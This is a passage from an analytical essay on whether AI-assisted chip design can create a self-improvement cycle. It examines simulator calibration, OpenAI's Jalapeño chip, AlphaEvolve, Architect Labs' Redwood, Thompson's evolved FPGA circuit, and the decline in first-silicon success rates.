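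But most of the bits in a picture are irrelevant to any particular question. titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied that a video of falling apples does not contain enough evidence to identify the law of gravity. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with less than three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. On video, both apples accelerate downwards at the same rate and show no sign of mutual attraction, which if anything counts against Newton's theory. The true explanation requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture, and simpler explanations fit equally well, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship.

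More video would not help much, because a twenty-first frame adds almost nothing once twenty have established a constant acceleration. Henry Cavendish used heavy balls, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure against draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s. General relativity needed still more precise evidence, including a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal also revealed that the essay's pictures of the apple and grass were generated by software that included neither theory of gravity, so a perfect reasoner studying them would have learned the rules of the graphics software.

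Part of this dispute is about wording. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory, whereas titotal took him to mean that it would have a fairly high probability. A superintelligence might well think of the theory early and still be unable to confirm it. For a chip designer, thinking of the right hypothesis is rarely enough, because the design depends on numerical values, such as how much crowded wires slow signals in a particular process.

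Observation matters more in Yudkowsky's story than in his conclusion. Ten years of thought about the first picture left two leading theories, and the first 128 bits of the second picture ruled out one of them. The third picture forced a major revision, and the fourth added little. This supports the more moderate claim that a reasoner with hypotheses already worked out may need very few observations to choose between them, provided those observations bear on the right question. That claim is also more useful to defenders of simulation.

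### Why chips are easier to predict than cells

Engineers design digital circuits to be predictable. Suppose a circuit runs at 1 volt, and each gate treats any input below 0.3 volts as a 0 and any input above 0.7 volts as a 1, but outputs a voltage within 0.05 volts of either 0 or 1. Interference of less than 0.25 volts then doesn't change the result, because the next gate restores the signal. Errors therefore don't build up over a chain of 100 gates, whereas an analogue circuit that made a signal 1% too large at each of 100 stages would output a signal 2.7 times its correct size. The clock similarly protects against timing errors, because a signal can arrive at any time before the next tick.

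Kaivola and colleagues provide some evidence of how well simulation works. A simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at 2 or 3 clock cycles a second, while the real chip ran at 2.66 billion. Before tapeout, a large server farm could simulate a total of no more than a few minutes of a single chip's running time. Even so, the first silicon of an Intel processor could typically start an operating system and run some useful software. The design usually needed another 9 to 12 months of work before it was good enough to sell, and few chips of any kind are right the first time.

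Biologists have had less success designing from existing knowledge. In 2016, Clyde Hutchison and colleagues reported that they had tried to design a bacterium with a minimal set of genes, based mainly on what was known about molecular biology. Their first design did not produce a living cell. They succeeded only after further experiments to find which genes the cell could do without, and they still didn't know the function of 149 of the 473 genes in the final version. Predicting the properties of materials from physics can also be difficult. The standard approximations to quantum mechanics underestimate silicon's band gap, which strongly affects how it conducts, by about half, although methods that require more computation come much closer.

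These examples illustrate a difference but don't measure its size. Digital circuits can also behave in ways that their logical description rules out. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues found that repeatedly accessing one row of cells in a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows. They caused such errors in 110 of the 129 modules they tested.

### The measurements inside a simulator

The example of silicon's band gap raises the main objection to this whole view. If standard calculations get such a basic property of silicon wrong, chip simulators must owe much of their accuracy to something other than physical theory. They owe it to the measurements behind their process design kits. In a simple textbook model, the current through a transistor that is fully on is

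I = ½ k (W ÷ L)(V − V₀)²,

where W and L are the width and length of its channel, V is the voltage on its gate, V₀ is the voltage at which it begins to conduct, and k reflects how easily charge moves through it. Physics supplies the form of the equation, but engineers usually get k and V₀ by fitting them to data. IEEE's *Parameter extraction* explains that accurate fitting begins with a structured programme of measurements on fabricated test devices, at many voltages, frequencies and temperatures. Modern models have hundreds of such constants, and *Compact Model Parameter Extraction via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2024) emphasises that engineers must fit them to each manufacturing process.

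A simulator is therefore partly a store of earlier feedback, and that feedback can go out of date even though the laws of physics stay the same. In *Surrogate-Assisted Compact-Model Extraction for SKY130 CMOS at 77 K*, Wang, Gzamouranis and colleagues (2026) studied transistors at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, at which the electronics in some scientific instruments have to work. Cooling changes so many of a transistor's properties that engineers have to recalibrate the room-temperature model. Other researchers had already measured 18 sizes of transistor at 77 kelvin and fitted a model to each, but the typical error of those models was still about 27.5% of the average current.

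Wang and colleagues reduced the error to 20.4% without new measurements. They simulated 10,000 sets of constants for each transistor, trained a neural network to imitate the simulator, and used both to search for constants that matched the existing data better. The study therefore supports both sides, because the model needed measurements from the new conditions, but more calculation then got more out of them. The improvement may not carry over to transistors of other sizes, because Wang and colleagues scored the models on the data they had used for fitting, and 38 of the 175 scored curves became noticeably worse.

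Some parts of a simulator need much less recalibration. The shapes and positions of the wires and the insulation between them determine a wire's capacitance, which affects how quickly its voltage can change. *AttentionCap* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict capacitance for several manufacturing processes and then needs only a few examples to adapt to a new one. The examples come from a program that solves the equations of electrostatics, so no one has to build a chip to get them. But the program needs the right dimensions, and solving the equations more accurately would not reveal an error in them. The capacitance of two flat plates is inversely proportional to the distance between them, so if the insulation is 5% thinner than the value in the factory's file, the true capacitance is about 5% higher than the calculated one.

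Defenders of simulation can reply that a few well-chosen tests are enough to update a simulator. In *Remembrance of Transistors Past*, Yu, Saxena and colleagues (2014) used measurements from earlier manufacturing processes to estimate the likely values of a transistor model's constants in a new process, and how those constants tended to vary together. They then updated these estimates with a very small set of new measurements, and validated the method on a commercial 28-nanometre process.

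So few measurements can be enough because the constants are correlated. If two constants had a correlation of 0.9 in past processes, accurately measuring only the first in the new process reduces the uncertainty about the second to √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of its previous value. A later version of the method, described in *Compact model parameter extraction using Bayesian inference, incomplete new measurements* (2016), also selects the voltages at which a measurement would provide the most information. In a doctoral thesis at MIT, Yu (2015) extended the approach from transistors to circuits, using very few new measurements to correct simulated performance for shifts in the manufacturing process.

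This reply greatly weakens the claim that a designer can learn only by building its own designs. Engineers can make these measurements on small test devices, and everyone who designs for that process can use the results. An AI could base a thousand chip designs on one set of measurements. It would still have to wait for the factory to make the test devices, but it could work on its designs while it waited and adjust them when the results arrived.

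The reply is less convincing when a new process differs greatly from earlier ones. The industry's move from flat transistors to ones with vertical fins changed the shape of the channel that carries current. Such a change can break the correlations the method depends on and make its estimates look more certain than they are. New measurements also help only if the model's equations can describe what the transistor does. For one transistor that Wang and colleagues examined closely, the original model and both of their improved versions predicted too much current at low voltages. They could not tell whether the fault lay in their search for constants or in the equations. If the equations are at fault, no choice of constants will correct the error, and engineers will have to work out which physical effect is missing.

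## The case that the cycle has already begun

A third group thinks the cycle has already started and is mainly interested in speeding it up. They point to hardware that engineers have built or prototyped. AI has changed the designs of several AI chips, engineers have run AI models on some of them, and their makers are working on successors.

The claim that the cycle has already begun is clearly right in a weak sense. Tom's Hardware reports that Cadence and Synopsys, two leading makers of chip design software, announced in 2023 and 2024 that engineers had completed hundreds of chip designs with the companies' AI-enhanced tools. Those tools mostly did narrow tasks, such as finding a better layout for a circuit that people had already designed. The cycle is complete only if the improved chip helps developers build an AI that designs chips better than the last one did.

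### Ricursive's thesis and record

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini created AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the blocks of a chip. In 2025 they founded Ricursive Intelligence to pursue this cycle. In its launch statement, the company described the cycle as a path towards artificial superintelligence (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025).

The founders gave their reasons in *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, one of their investors. They begin with scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models become more capable as developers use more computation on them. A chip designed around the models it will run does more useful work, which has the same effect as adding computation. But chip design takes two to three years, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, and AI methods change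 faster than that. A team that starts a chip today therefore has to guess what models will look like when the chip is finished, while AI researchers have to make do with chips designed for older methods.

If chip design took days or weeks, engineers could design a chip for a new kind of model, researchers could adjust the model to suit the chip, and together the chip and model would help them develop the next ones sooner. Mirhoseini calls this co-evolution and considers it a type of recursive self-improvement. But she said that "right now we can't have much of co-design between chips and models" because chips take so long to design.

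The founders expect to train their system mainly on synthetic designs, which they can generate in far greater numbers than any customer could supply. If a simulator evaluates those designs, the system will learn the simulator's mistakes too.

Ricursive has announced much more than it has shown. According to Infobae, investors put in $35 million and another $300 million some months later, at a valuation of $4 billion. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2026, the founders said their platform optimises a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks. They said it produces wavy layouts, which they said they would describe in more detail later, and talked about what would become possible if a chip took a week to design. Ricursive announced no new contracts with manufacturers and no dates for mass production.

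Ricursive has released a language model, Ripple-65B, which DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* describes as a general-purpose version of the model in the company's chip design platform. By Ricursive's own figures, it scored 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step programming tasks, narrowly beating an open model with almost eight times as many parameters. That is a respectable result for a young company, but the test doesn't cover chip design, and the founders' best evidence about hardware is still their work at Google.

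### Jalapeño's timetable

OpenAI has gone further, because it has a working chip. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) and the chipmaker Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed for inference, or running trained models. OpenAI said its models had sped up parts of the design and the chip strengthens a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure makes training and serving models more efficient, which leads to better models, better products, more revenue and then more infrastructure. Most of this flywheel depends on customers and money. It would work even if people had designed every circuit, so it doesn't show that AI is improving itself.

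The figure that attracted most attention was nine months from initial design to tapeout. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an annual chip conference, makes clear that the count starts with the first RTL code. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members. The main dates are:

| Date | Stage |
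|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and design work begin |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL, counting back nine months from tapeout |
| November 2025 | Tapeout |
| June 2026 | OpenAI unveils the chip, with samples running AI models in the lab |
| August 2026 | First detailed results, with a revised version already in the factory |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
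| 2027 | Planned growth in production, mostly late in the year |

Shan and colleagues take the quick schedule as a sign that AI speeds up chip design. They also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. Nobody can separate AI's effect from these other causes without a similar project that did not use AI. The 15-month project behind Google's first TPU, a much simpler chip, suggests that a determined company could move fast before AI could write chip code.

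ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI made major changes to the design up to the day it froze the RTL, which is better evidence for Ricursive's thesis. The team started without a complete specification and repeatedly simulated the AI workloads, revised the circuits and checked the results. AI helped shorten each round. This process let the team respond to changes in AI models later than a slower one would have.

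Large-scale deployment had apparently not begun by the start of December 2026. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that OpenAI was still negotiating to put about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy. *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026) says this would be the chip's first large-scale deployment, and notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

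### What the circuit percentages measure

OpenAI started using its o3-mini model on Jalapeño in early 2025. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, a post published after the August results, describes how OpenAI's models looked for better adders, multipliers and other arithmetic circuits. The models tried different logic and different ways of dividing a calculation between clock cycles, and found hardware that several operations could share. One new multiplier needed about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder also needed about 15% less cell area and still took two cycles.

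Cell area is the combined area of a circuit's logic gates. It excludes the gaps between gates and generally the large blocks of memory, so a circuit with 15% less cell area may take up more than 85% of its former space on the chip. The multiplier's figure comes from synthesis, before layout.

For larger parts of the chip, OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced cell area by about 13% in the vector unit, which performs the same operation on many numbers at once. It estimates a 10% reduction in the matrix unit, which does most of the multiplication. Shan and colleagues also give 10% for the matrix unit, but only 8% for the vector unit's area. Both vector figures could be right if the 8% refers to an area that includes memory and wiring.

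ServeTheHome reports a much larger gain, 56% over a human baseline, for multiplying numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format. It describes this as an improvement in "PPA" (power, performance and area) but doesn't specify which of the three improved. If it was area, and the multipliers were in the matrix unit, cutting 18% of the unit by 56% would account for the whole 10% saving. The multipliers could therefore hardly have filled more than about a fifth of the unit. The saving would be a smaller share of the whole chip.

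OpenAI says that bring-up, the first testing of the manufactured chip, confirmed that these changes work, whereas most claims about AI-designed circuits are never tested beyond simulation. But OpenAI did not report making a second Jalapeño with the human-designed circuits, so its savings figures come from comparing design files. That comparison is good enough for area, since the layout fixes the size of every gate, but it would be weaker evidence for power.

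Human designers might also have found some of the savings if they had spent longer on a first-generation chip. OpenAI's work with AMD is a harder test because AMD had already optimised its circuits heavily. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on AMD's flagship graphics chip design, and says AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacturing. On a forthcoming processor, AMD verified gains of less than 10% across key blocks. The 14% figure is the best case, but even a typical gain of a few per cent would be valuable on circuits that were already heavily optimised. It would also mean that AI can improve chips used for training as well as inference.

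### Measured work per watt

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures the whole process of answering a request. OpenAI counted tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and divided the count by each chip's rated power. The table shows peak results for three openly available models. The last column gives the comparison per chip, calculated by multiplying the results by the power ratings (700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300).

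| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia, tokens per second per kilowatt | Jalapeño's ratio per watt | Jalapeño's ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 (GB200) | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 (GB300) | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 (GB300) | 1.5 | 0.8 |

On the two larger models, one Jalapeño does less work than one Nvidia chip but has half the power rating. This suits OpenAI because, according to Shan and colleagues, electricity limits its data centres more than money does. In these tests, Jalapeño drew no more than 550 watts for any sustained period. Comparing measured power could therefore give different ratios, depending on how far the Nvidia chips stayed below their own ratings.

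OpenAI's most dramatic figure, a 104-fold advantage on DeepSeek R1, is easy to misread because it compares the systems at the fastest rate at which the GB300 could send tokens to a single user. At that rate, the GB300's total output falls to about 1% of its peak.

OpenAI supplied all the numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in its lab. They had not seen results for long tasks with many exchanges, and such tasks strain a system more. They also thought Nvidia's newer Rubin chip was a fairer comparison, since it has the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño. In their comparison with Nvidia's published results, Jalapeño was still ahead of Rubin per megawatt and about level per dollar.

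These are strong results for a first chip, but we can infer little from them about what AI contributed. OpenAI attributes the efficiency mainly to an architecture that keeps data close to the circuits that use it and reduces communication delays. Smaller arithmetic units left room for more computing power, but savings of about 10% in two kinds of unit probably explain only a small part of a 50% to 90% advantage.

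### Software that AI wrote for the chip

AI's contribution is easier to see in Jalapeño's kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on the chip. An AI started from correct kernels and searched for faster versions. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, its versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. OpenAI notes that this speedup does not apply to the whole model.

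Here the AI gets real feedback quickly, because running a kernel on the chip shows whether its answer is right and how long it took. The AI can then correct the kernel without waiting for a factory. OpenAI used its coding agent Codex, with a model it calls GPT-Astra, to get three models running at high performance within two months, though it had not originally planned for those models. According to Shan and colleagues, people took part in the early kernel work but later handed more of it to a larger internal version of Codex. OpenAI also has a simulator of Jalapeño that comes within 5% of measured performance, so the team can test ideas before running them on hardware.

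This success complicates Ricursive's argument. If AI can rewrite a chip's software within weeks, the same chip can handle many changes in AI models, and rapid chip design becomes less urgent. But software can't add memory or arithmetic units, so a sufficiently different model would still need a new chip.

Jalapeño is an inference chip, so it would contribute to better AI indirectly. OpenAI plans to keep using chips from Nvidia and others for both training and inference, and Jalapeño could free some of those chips for training. It could also help with reinforcement learning by running the inference that generates a model's many attempts at a task. The model then learns from the attempts that score well. OpenAI has not quantified either benefit in its announcements of the chip.

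Feedback from a built chip is already informing the next design. Shan and colleagues report that the revised version does about 25% more work per watt and can record its own activity in much more detail, a change they think engineers probably made after running the first version. However, there is no indication of how much of this feedback an AI retained.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

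Google's AlphaEvolve has come closer to completing the cycle once, although its main result was in software. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It keeps a collection of programs, and Google's Gemini models propose changes to the promising ones. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best join the collection as starting points for more changes.

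Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the RTL of an arithmetic circuit used for matrix multiplication in TPUs, which Google's engineers had already heavily optimised. It found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, and Google planned to include it in a future TPU. However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that the synthesis tools had independently found the same saving at a later step. The rewrite shows that a language model can find a valid improvement in a production circuit, but it may not have made the finished chip any smaller.

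AlphaEvolve's work on a matrix multiplication kernel had a clearer effect. TPUs split large matrices into tiles that fit in their fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule to choose tile sizes, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. Changing the tiles doesn't change the calculation, so no candidate could gain speed by producing wrong results. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked generally.

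The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's experts had written, and this reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of training time. In a three-month training run, 1% is a little less than a day.

This is the best example so far of AI speeding up the development of its own successors, because Gemini models found the improvement, engineers measured it on real hardware, and Google used it to train Gemini. But the hardware stayed the same, so it is an example of Forethought's software loop. There is also no evidence that a Gemini model trained slightly sooner was better at finding the next kernel. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that improving the next version of AlphaEvolve in this way takes months.

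### Redwood, a prototype that works on its own speed

Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, has made the boldest claim about automation. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the startup's AI system took Redwood, a small inference accelerator, from a written specification to a working FPGA implementation in less than two weeks. When engineers changed the specification, a new version was running on the FPGA within 48 hours. *Redwood* (2026) lists what the AI generated, including the performance model, RTL, tests, formal proofs, firmware and kernels. The company says the first RTL it moved from simulation to the FPGA showed no errors.

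Redwood's measured performance is modest. It produced 12.1 tokens per second running Qwen3 0.6B, a very small language model, compared with 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power computer for robots and similar machines. But the FPGA ran at 250 MHz and the Jetson at 1,020 MHz, so Redwood produced about 1.8 times as many tokens per clock cycle.

The claimed 3.4-fold advantage in speed per watt is a projection for a chip that has not been made yet. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Architect Labs projects that a version made with Samsung's 8-nanometre process would produce 49 tokens per second using 1.335 watts, compared with the Jetson's 28 tokens per second using 2.59 watts. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that the company calibrated the projection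 with measurements from the FPGA. The projected speed almost exactly matches the FPGA's result scaled up to the Jetson's clock speed (12.1 × 1,020 ÷ 250 ≈ 49.4). If the company calculated it that way, the estimate assumes that Redwood can run four times as fast in silicon as on the FPGA and that its memory can keep up.

The company's next design, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite that exists only in simulation, shows why Redwood's clock speed is uncertain. Frostbite reached 800 MHz in early synthesis but only 500 MHz in the final layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. If Redwood slowed by the same proportion, it would produce about 31 tokens per second, only just ahead of the Jetson. Nvidia has also announced a faster successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027.

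Frostbite's development shows how an AI can correct some mistakes before anyone makes a chip. Its agents first wrote a 141-page design document, which the team deleted after generating the first RTL because many of the estimates were "well off what was physically possible". The company also tested Frostbite on fifteen programs that it had not used for tuning. On those programs, Frostbite's projected performance per watt was 3.8 times that of an unnamed conventional processor core, compared with 6.0 times on the ten programs used for tuning.

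Architect Labs also ran an experiment on Redwood that it calls an early form of recursive self-improvement. Engineers ran a Qwen3 model on the FPGA, connected it to their design system and had it look for ways to speed up its own operations. It found several improvements to the kernels and circuit timing. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* says this is much narrower than what people usually mean by autonomous self-improvement.

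The experiment connects an AI to the hardware it runs on, and a design change can take effect on an FPGA within days. But a faster Redwood would still run the same Qwen3 with the same weights, so the model's suggestions would come sooner but be no better. It would presumably have made much the same suggestions on an ordinary graphics chip. The connection would matter only if the extra speed let the model find improvements it could not otherwise have found, or helped someone train a better model.

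Other groups report similarly fast design. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a system of AI agents that designed an inference accelerator in 80 hours, starting from a research paper about compressing a model's data. They fitted the design to an FPGA at 125 MHz. Their previous version, from December 2025, had built a simple processor in 12 hours, and they say the new one can handle tasks 80 times as large. They credit this improvement to both their own software and newer AI models. Since other companies developed those models on existing chips, the system became a better designer without help from the hardware it had designed.

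### What people still decided

In every project, people chose what to build and what would count as better. OpenAI's engineers decided to make an inference chip, to use one design for every stage of answering a request, and to give it a predictable structure that AI could program easily. Broadcom's engineers did much of the work of turning the design into silicon, and Celestica helped with the boards and racks. AMD decided which of the AI's changes to send for manufacturing.

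Google's engineers chose the circuit and the kernel for AlphaEvolve to work on and wrote the evaluators that scored its attempts. For Redwood, two human architects wrote the specification that set the goals for all of the AI's later work. The AI had more freedom with Frostbite, where it chose the architecture itself, but Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports that the team selected the programs the processor should run well and the criteria for judging it.

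People also remained in charge of how the AI systems worked. *EdgeALM* (2026) describes agents that write software for a custom accelerator, test it on an FPGA and use each failure to guide the next revision. Human engineers set the goals, monitor progress and decide whether the agents' procedure needs to change, so people are still a large part of the system that improves the software.

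## How far built hardware departs from its prediction

A designer learns most from building when the finished hardware does something no calculation predicted. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced the best-known example in the 1990s by letting an automatic search test its circuits on a real chip. Commercial chips fail more often than his circuit did, but mostly for reasons that involve no new physics.

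### The circuit that used its chip's physics

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidates, then forms the next generation by combining and randomly altering the best. The tones were square waves of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, and the circuit had to output 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

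The search used a 10-by-10 corner of an FPGA with 4,096 logic cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and which neighbours it took signals from. Thompson supplied no clock and no outside components that could measure time. A clock would have made the task easy, because the circuit could have counted ticks between changes in the input. Each cell passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, but half a cycle of the slower tone lasts 500,000 nanoseconds, so the cells had to respond to intervals about 100,000 times as long as their delay.

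A computer loaded each of the 50 candidates onto the chip in turn, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output. A candidate scored well if its output differed greatly between the two tones. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best early circuits did little more than copy the input. By about generation 3,500, the output was almost exactly what Thompson wanted.

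Thompson fixed the cells' outputs at constant values to find out which cells mattered. About two thirds made no difference. A few others mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output, and fixing one of these made the result much worse. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) likewise notes that seemingly unnecessary parts were essential. Thompson suggested that the cells with no path to the output influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

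A logic simulator cannot represent this kind of influence, because in it, cells affect the output only through the connections in the design file. It would have given the circuit the same score with or without the isolated cells. A detailed enough electrical simulation might have captured the effect, but only with accurate data on stray interactions that chip designers normally try to suppress.

The circuit was also sensitive to its position on the chip and to temperature. When Thompson loaded it onto a different 10-by-10 area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It worked properly across the roughly 10°C range present during the search, but less well outside it. Another member of the final population was almost perfect in the new position, and it took only about 100 more generations to restore perfect performance.

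This experiment supports the view that designers must build and measure, because the search found a working circuit that a logic simulator would have missed. But Thompson could use very little of the result elsewhere. The 1,800 bits described a solution for one patch of silicon over one range of temperatures, and he had to investigate further to learn anything general from it. Durand and Lesley's propeller charts, by contrast, covered propellers that nobody had tested.

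The fragility came partly from the scoring. The computer tested each candidate in only one place, so a candidate that failed elsewhere scored no worse. In later experiments with his colleague Paul Layzell, Thompson scored candidates on several FPGAs under different conditions, and the search produced a circuit that worked on all of them. A designer can therefore get more general results from real hardware by varying the hardware, but this requires more measurements.

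The experiment also depended on a chip that a computer could rewire in moments. If each generation had required three months to manufacture new chips, 5,000 generations would have taken 1,250 years. An AI that designs permanent circuits can't build and test every candidate, so it has to rely on predictions for nearly all of them. Clocks, standard gates and voltage margins help make those predictions reliable by keeping out the kind of effect that Thompson's circuit exploited, but they may also rule out some very efficient designs.

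### How often chips work the first time

Commercial designers accept those restrictions, yet few of their chips are right at the first attempt. The longest record is a survey that Siemens EDA runs every two years with Wilson Research Group. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, published on Siemens EDA's training site, puts the share of custom chips that succeeded with first silicon at 30% to 33% between 2010 and 2020, apart from a dip to 26% in 2018. It has fallen since then:

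| Survey | Success with first silicon | Participants, including those working on FPGAs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 1,492 |
| 2022 | 24% | 980 |
| 2024 | 14% | 597 |
| 2026 | 5% | 604 |

The 2020 figures come from Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (2020). Siemens' *Part 12* (2023) gives the success rate for 2022, and SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives the number of participants. The 2024 figures come from Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024).

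The fall in the success rate between 2022 and 2024 is the least reliable part of the trend. According to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), the survey stopped recruiting from industry lists in 2024 and began using a commercial provider of participants, although the 2024 report describes recruitment from industry lists. The change seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who might be more likely to know about failures outside the logic. But the success rate also fell between 2020 and 2022 and between 2024 and 2026, when the method did not change. Siemens EDA's 2026 survey had 320 participants working on custom chips. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 5% would be about 2.4 percentage points, much too small to explain the drop from 14.4%.

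A company can also choose to accept a lower success rate. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Matt Graham of Cadence describes companies that went from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring in proportion. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, or revised versions made after the first silicon. A company that has budgeted for a second version has less reason to spend months looking for the last fault in the first. The survey therefore measures how much checking companies choose to do as well as how accurately they can predict a chip's behaviour.

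AI has not visibly reversed the decline. Verification Academy reports that 82.8% of the 2026 participants use AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated. Designs have become harder over the same period, so the survey can't show what the success rate would have been without AI.

### Physics, logic and interactions

Some chip failures could have been found without building the chip. A proof can find a logic error, and running the customer's software on a simulated chip could reveal that the specification asks for the wrong number format. Somebody has to measure a physical device only when signals travel through crowded wires more slowly than the design kit predicts.

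Logic and functional flaws were the most common cause of respins in the surveys of 2020, 2022 and 2024, and Siemens EDA still calls them a major contributor in 2026. Foster traces most of them to design errors, and also mentions changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications. Estimates of how much specifications contribute are rough. Schirrmeister read the 2024 survey as showing that 70% of respins were design errors due to changes in the specification. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*, Arturo Salz says "something like 60-plus percent" were due to specification issues, including misreadings. Both men work for Synopsys, which sells tools to prevent such errors, and neither figure separates wrong specifications from misreadings of correct ones.

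Physical causes are common too. In its 2018 survey, Siemens found that functional and clocking flaws had become less common since 2012. It attributed the lower success rate in 2018 to other problems, such as signals arriving too early or too late, voltage lost along power wires, and circuits that mix analogue and digital signals. *Analog surges as cause of IC respins* (Dempsey, 2020) reports that two years later, respondents blamed the tuning of analogue circuits in 41% of cases, almost twice the 2018 share.

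The analogue problem mostly affected chips made with older factory processes. When it appeared again in 2022, Siemens found that processes of 7 nanometres or below accounted for only about 16% of cases, and that even designs at 150 nanometres and larger had such failures. Factories have been measuring processes that old for decades, so a shortage of basic data is unlikely to be the cause. A better explanation may be that analogue circuits lack the margins that let digital gates ignore small errors. Foster suggests that designers are putting more analogue circuitry on chips of every kind.

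Adding these percentages doesn't give the share of failures that only built silicon could reveal. One respin can have several causes, so the totals exceed 100%. A physical cause may also have been predictable. For example, a team might lose voltage along a power wire because it skipped an analysis that would have shown the problem. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that by 2024 logic errors were still the leading cause but were stable or falling, while errors related to yield, reliability, safety and security were increasing. Yield and reliability depend heavily on manufacturing, but safety and security flaws often don't.

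FPGA projects offer a rough way to separate design errors from problems with the physical chip. Their designers use a chip that another company has already manufactured and measured, so they avoid most of the risk from unfamiliar transistors. Even so, Verification Academy reports that 98% of the FPGA participants who answered the question in 2026 had at least one significant bug reach production. Engineers may test FPGA designs less because they can repair them after delivery, but the figure still suggests that errors in logic, software and specifications are enough to cause significant bugs in almost every project, even when the chip itself is well understood.

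Some physical effects also become checkable in software once engineers understand them. If a signal passes between two parts of a chip that run on different clocks, it may change just as the receiving circuit reads it. The circuit can then stay between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time, a condition called metastability. Foster notes that simulating the RTL cannot show these bugs and that they are hard to reproduce in the laboratory. But a program can read the same RTL and flag signals that cross between clocks without proper protection. In 2020, 88% of custom chip projects had at least two independent clocks, so this check saves many designers from having to discover the effect in a built chip.

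A harder group of failures comes from interactions that could be computed in principle but would take too long. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail under real operating conditions even when every block is correct, every formal property passes and the software starts in emulation. Even with no unknown physics involved, a fault might appear only when a particular program, a sudden change in power and a recovery from an earlier error occur together.

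The limit in these cases is the number of clock cycles that engineers can run before manufacture. *Siemens beschleunigt Verifizierung von KI-Chips mit NVIDIA-Technologie auf Billionen von Zyklen*, a German press release from a company that sells chip-verification equipment, puts the practical limit of simulation and emulation at millions of cycles, or a few billion at best. In April 2026, Siemens (2026) announced that it and Nvidia had run trillions of cycles of a chip design on FPGAs within days. At 50 million cycles a second, ten trillion cycles take a little over two days. A finished chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would need less than an hour and a half.

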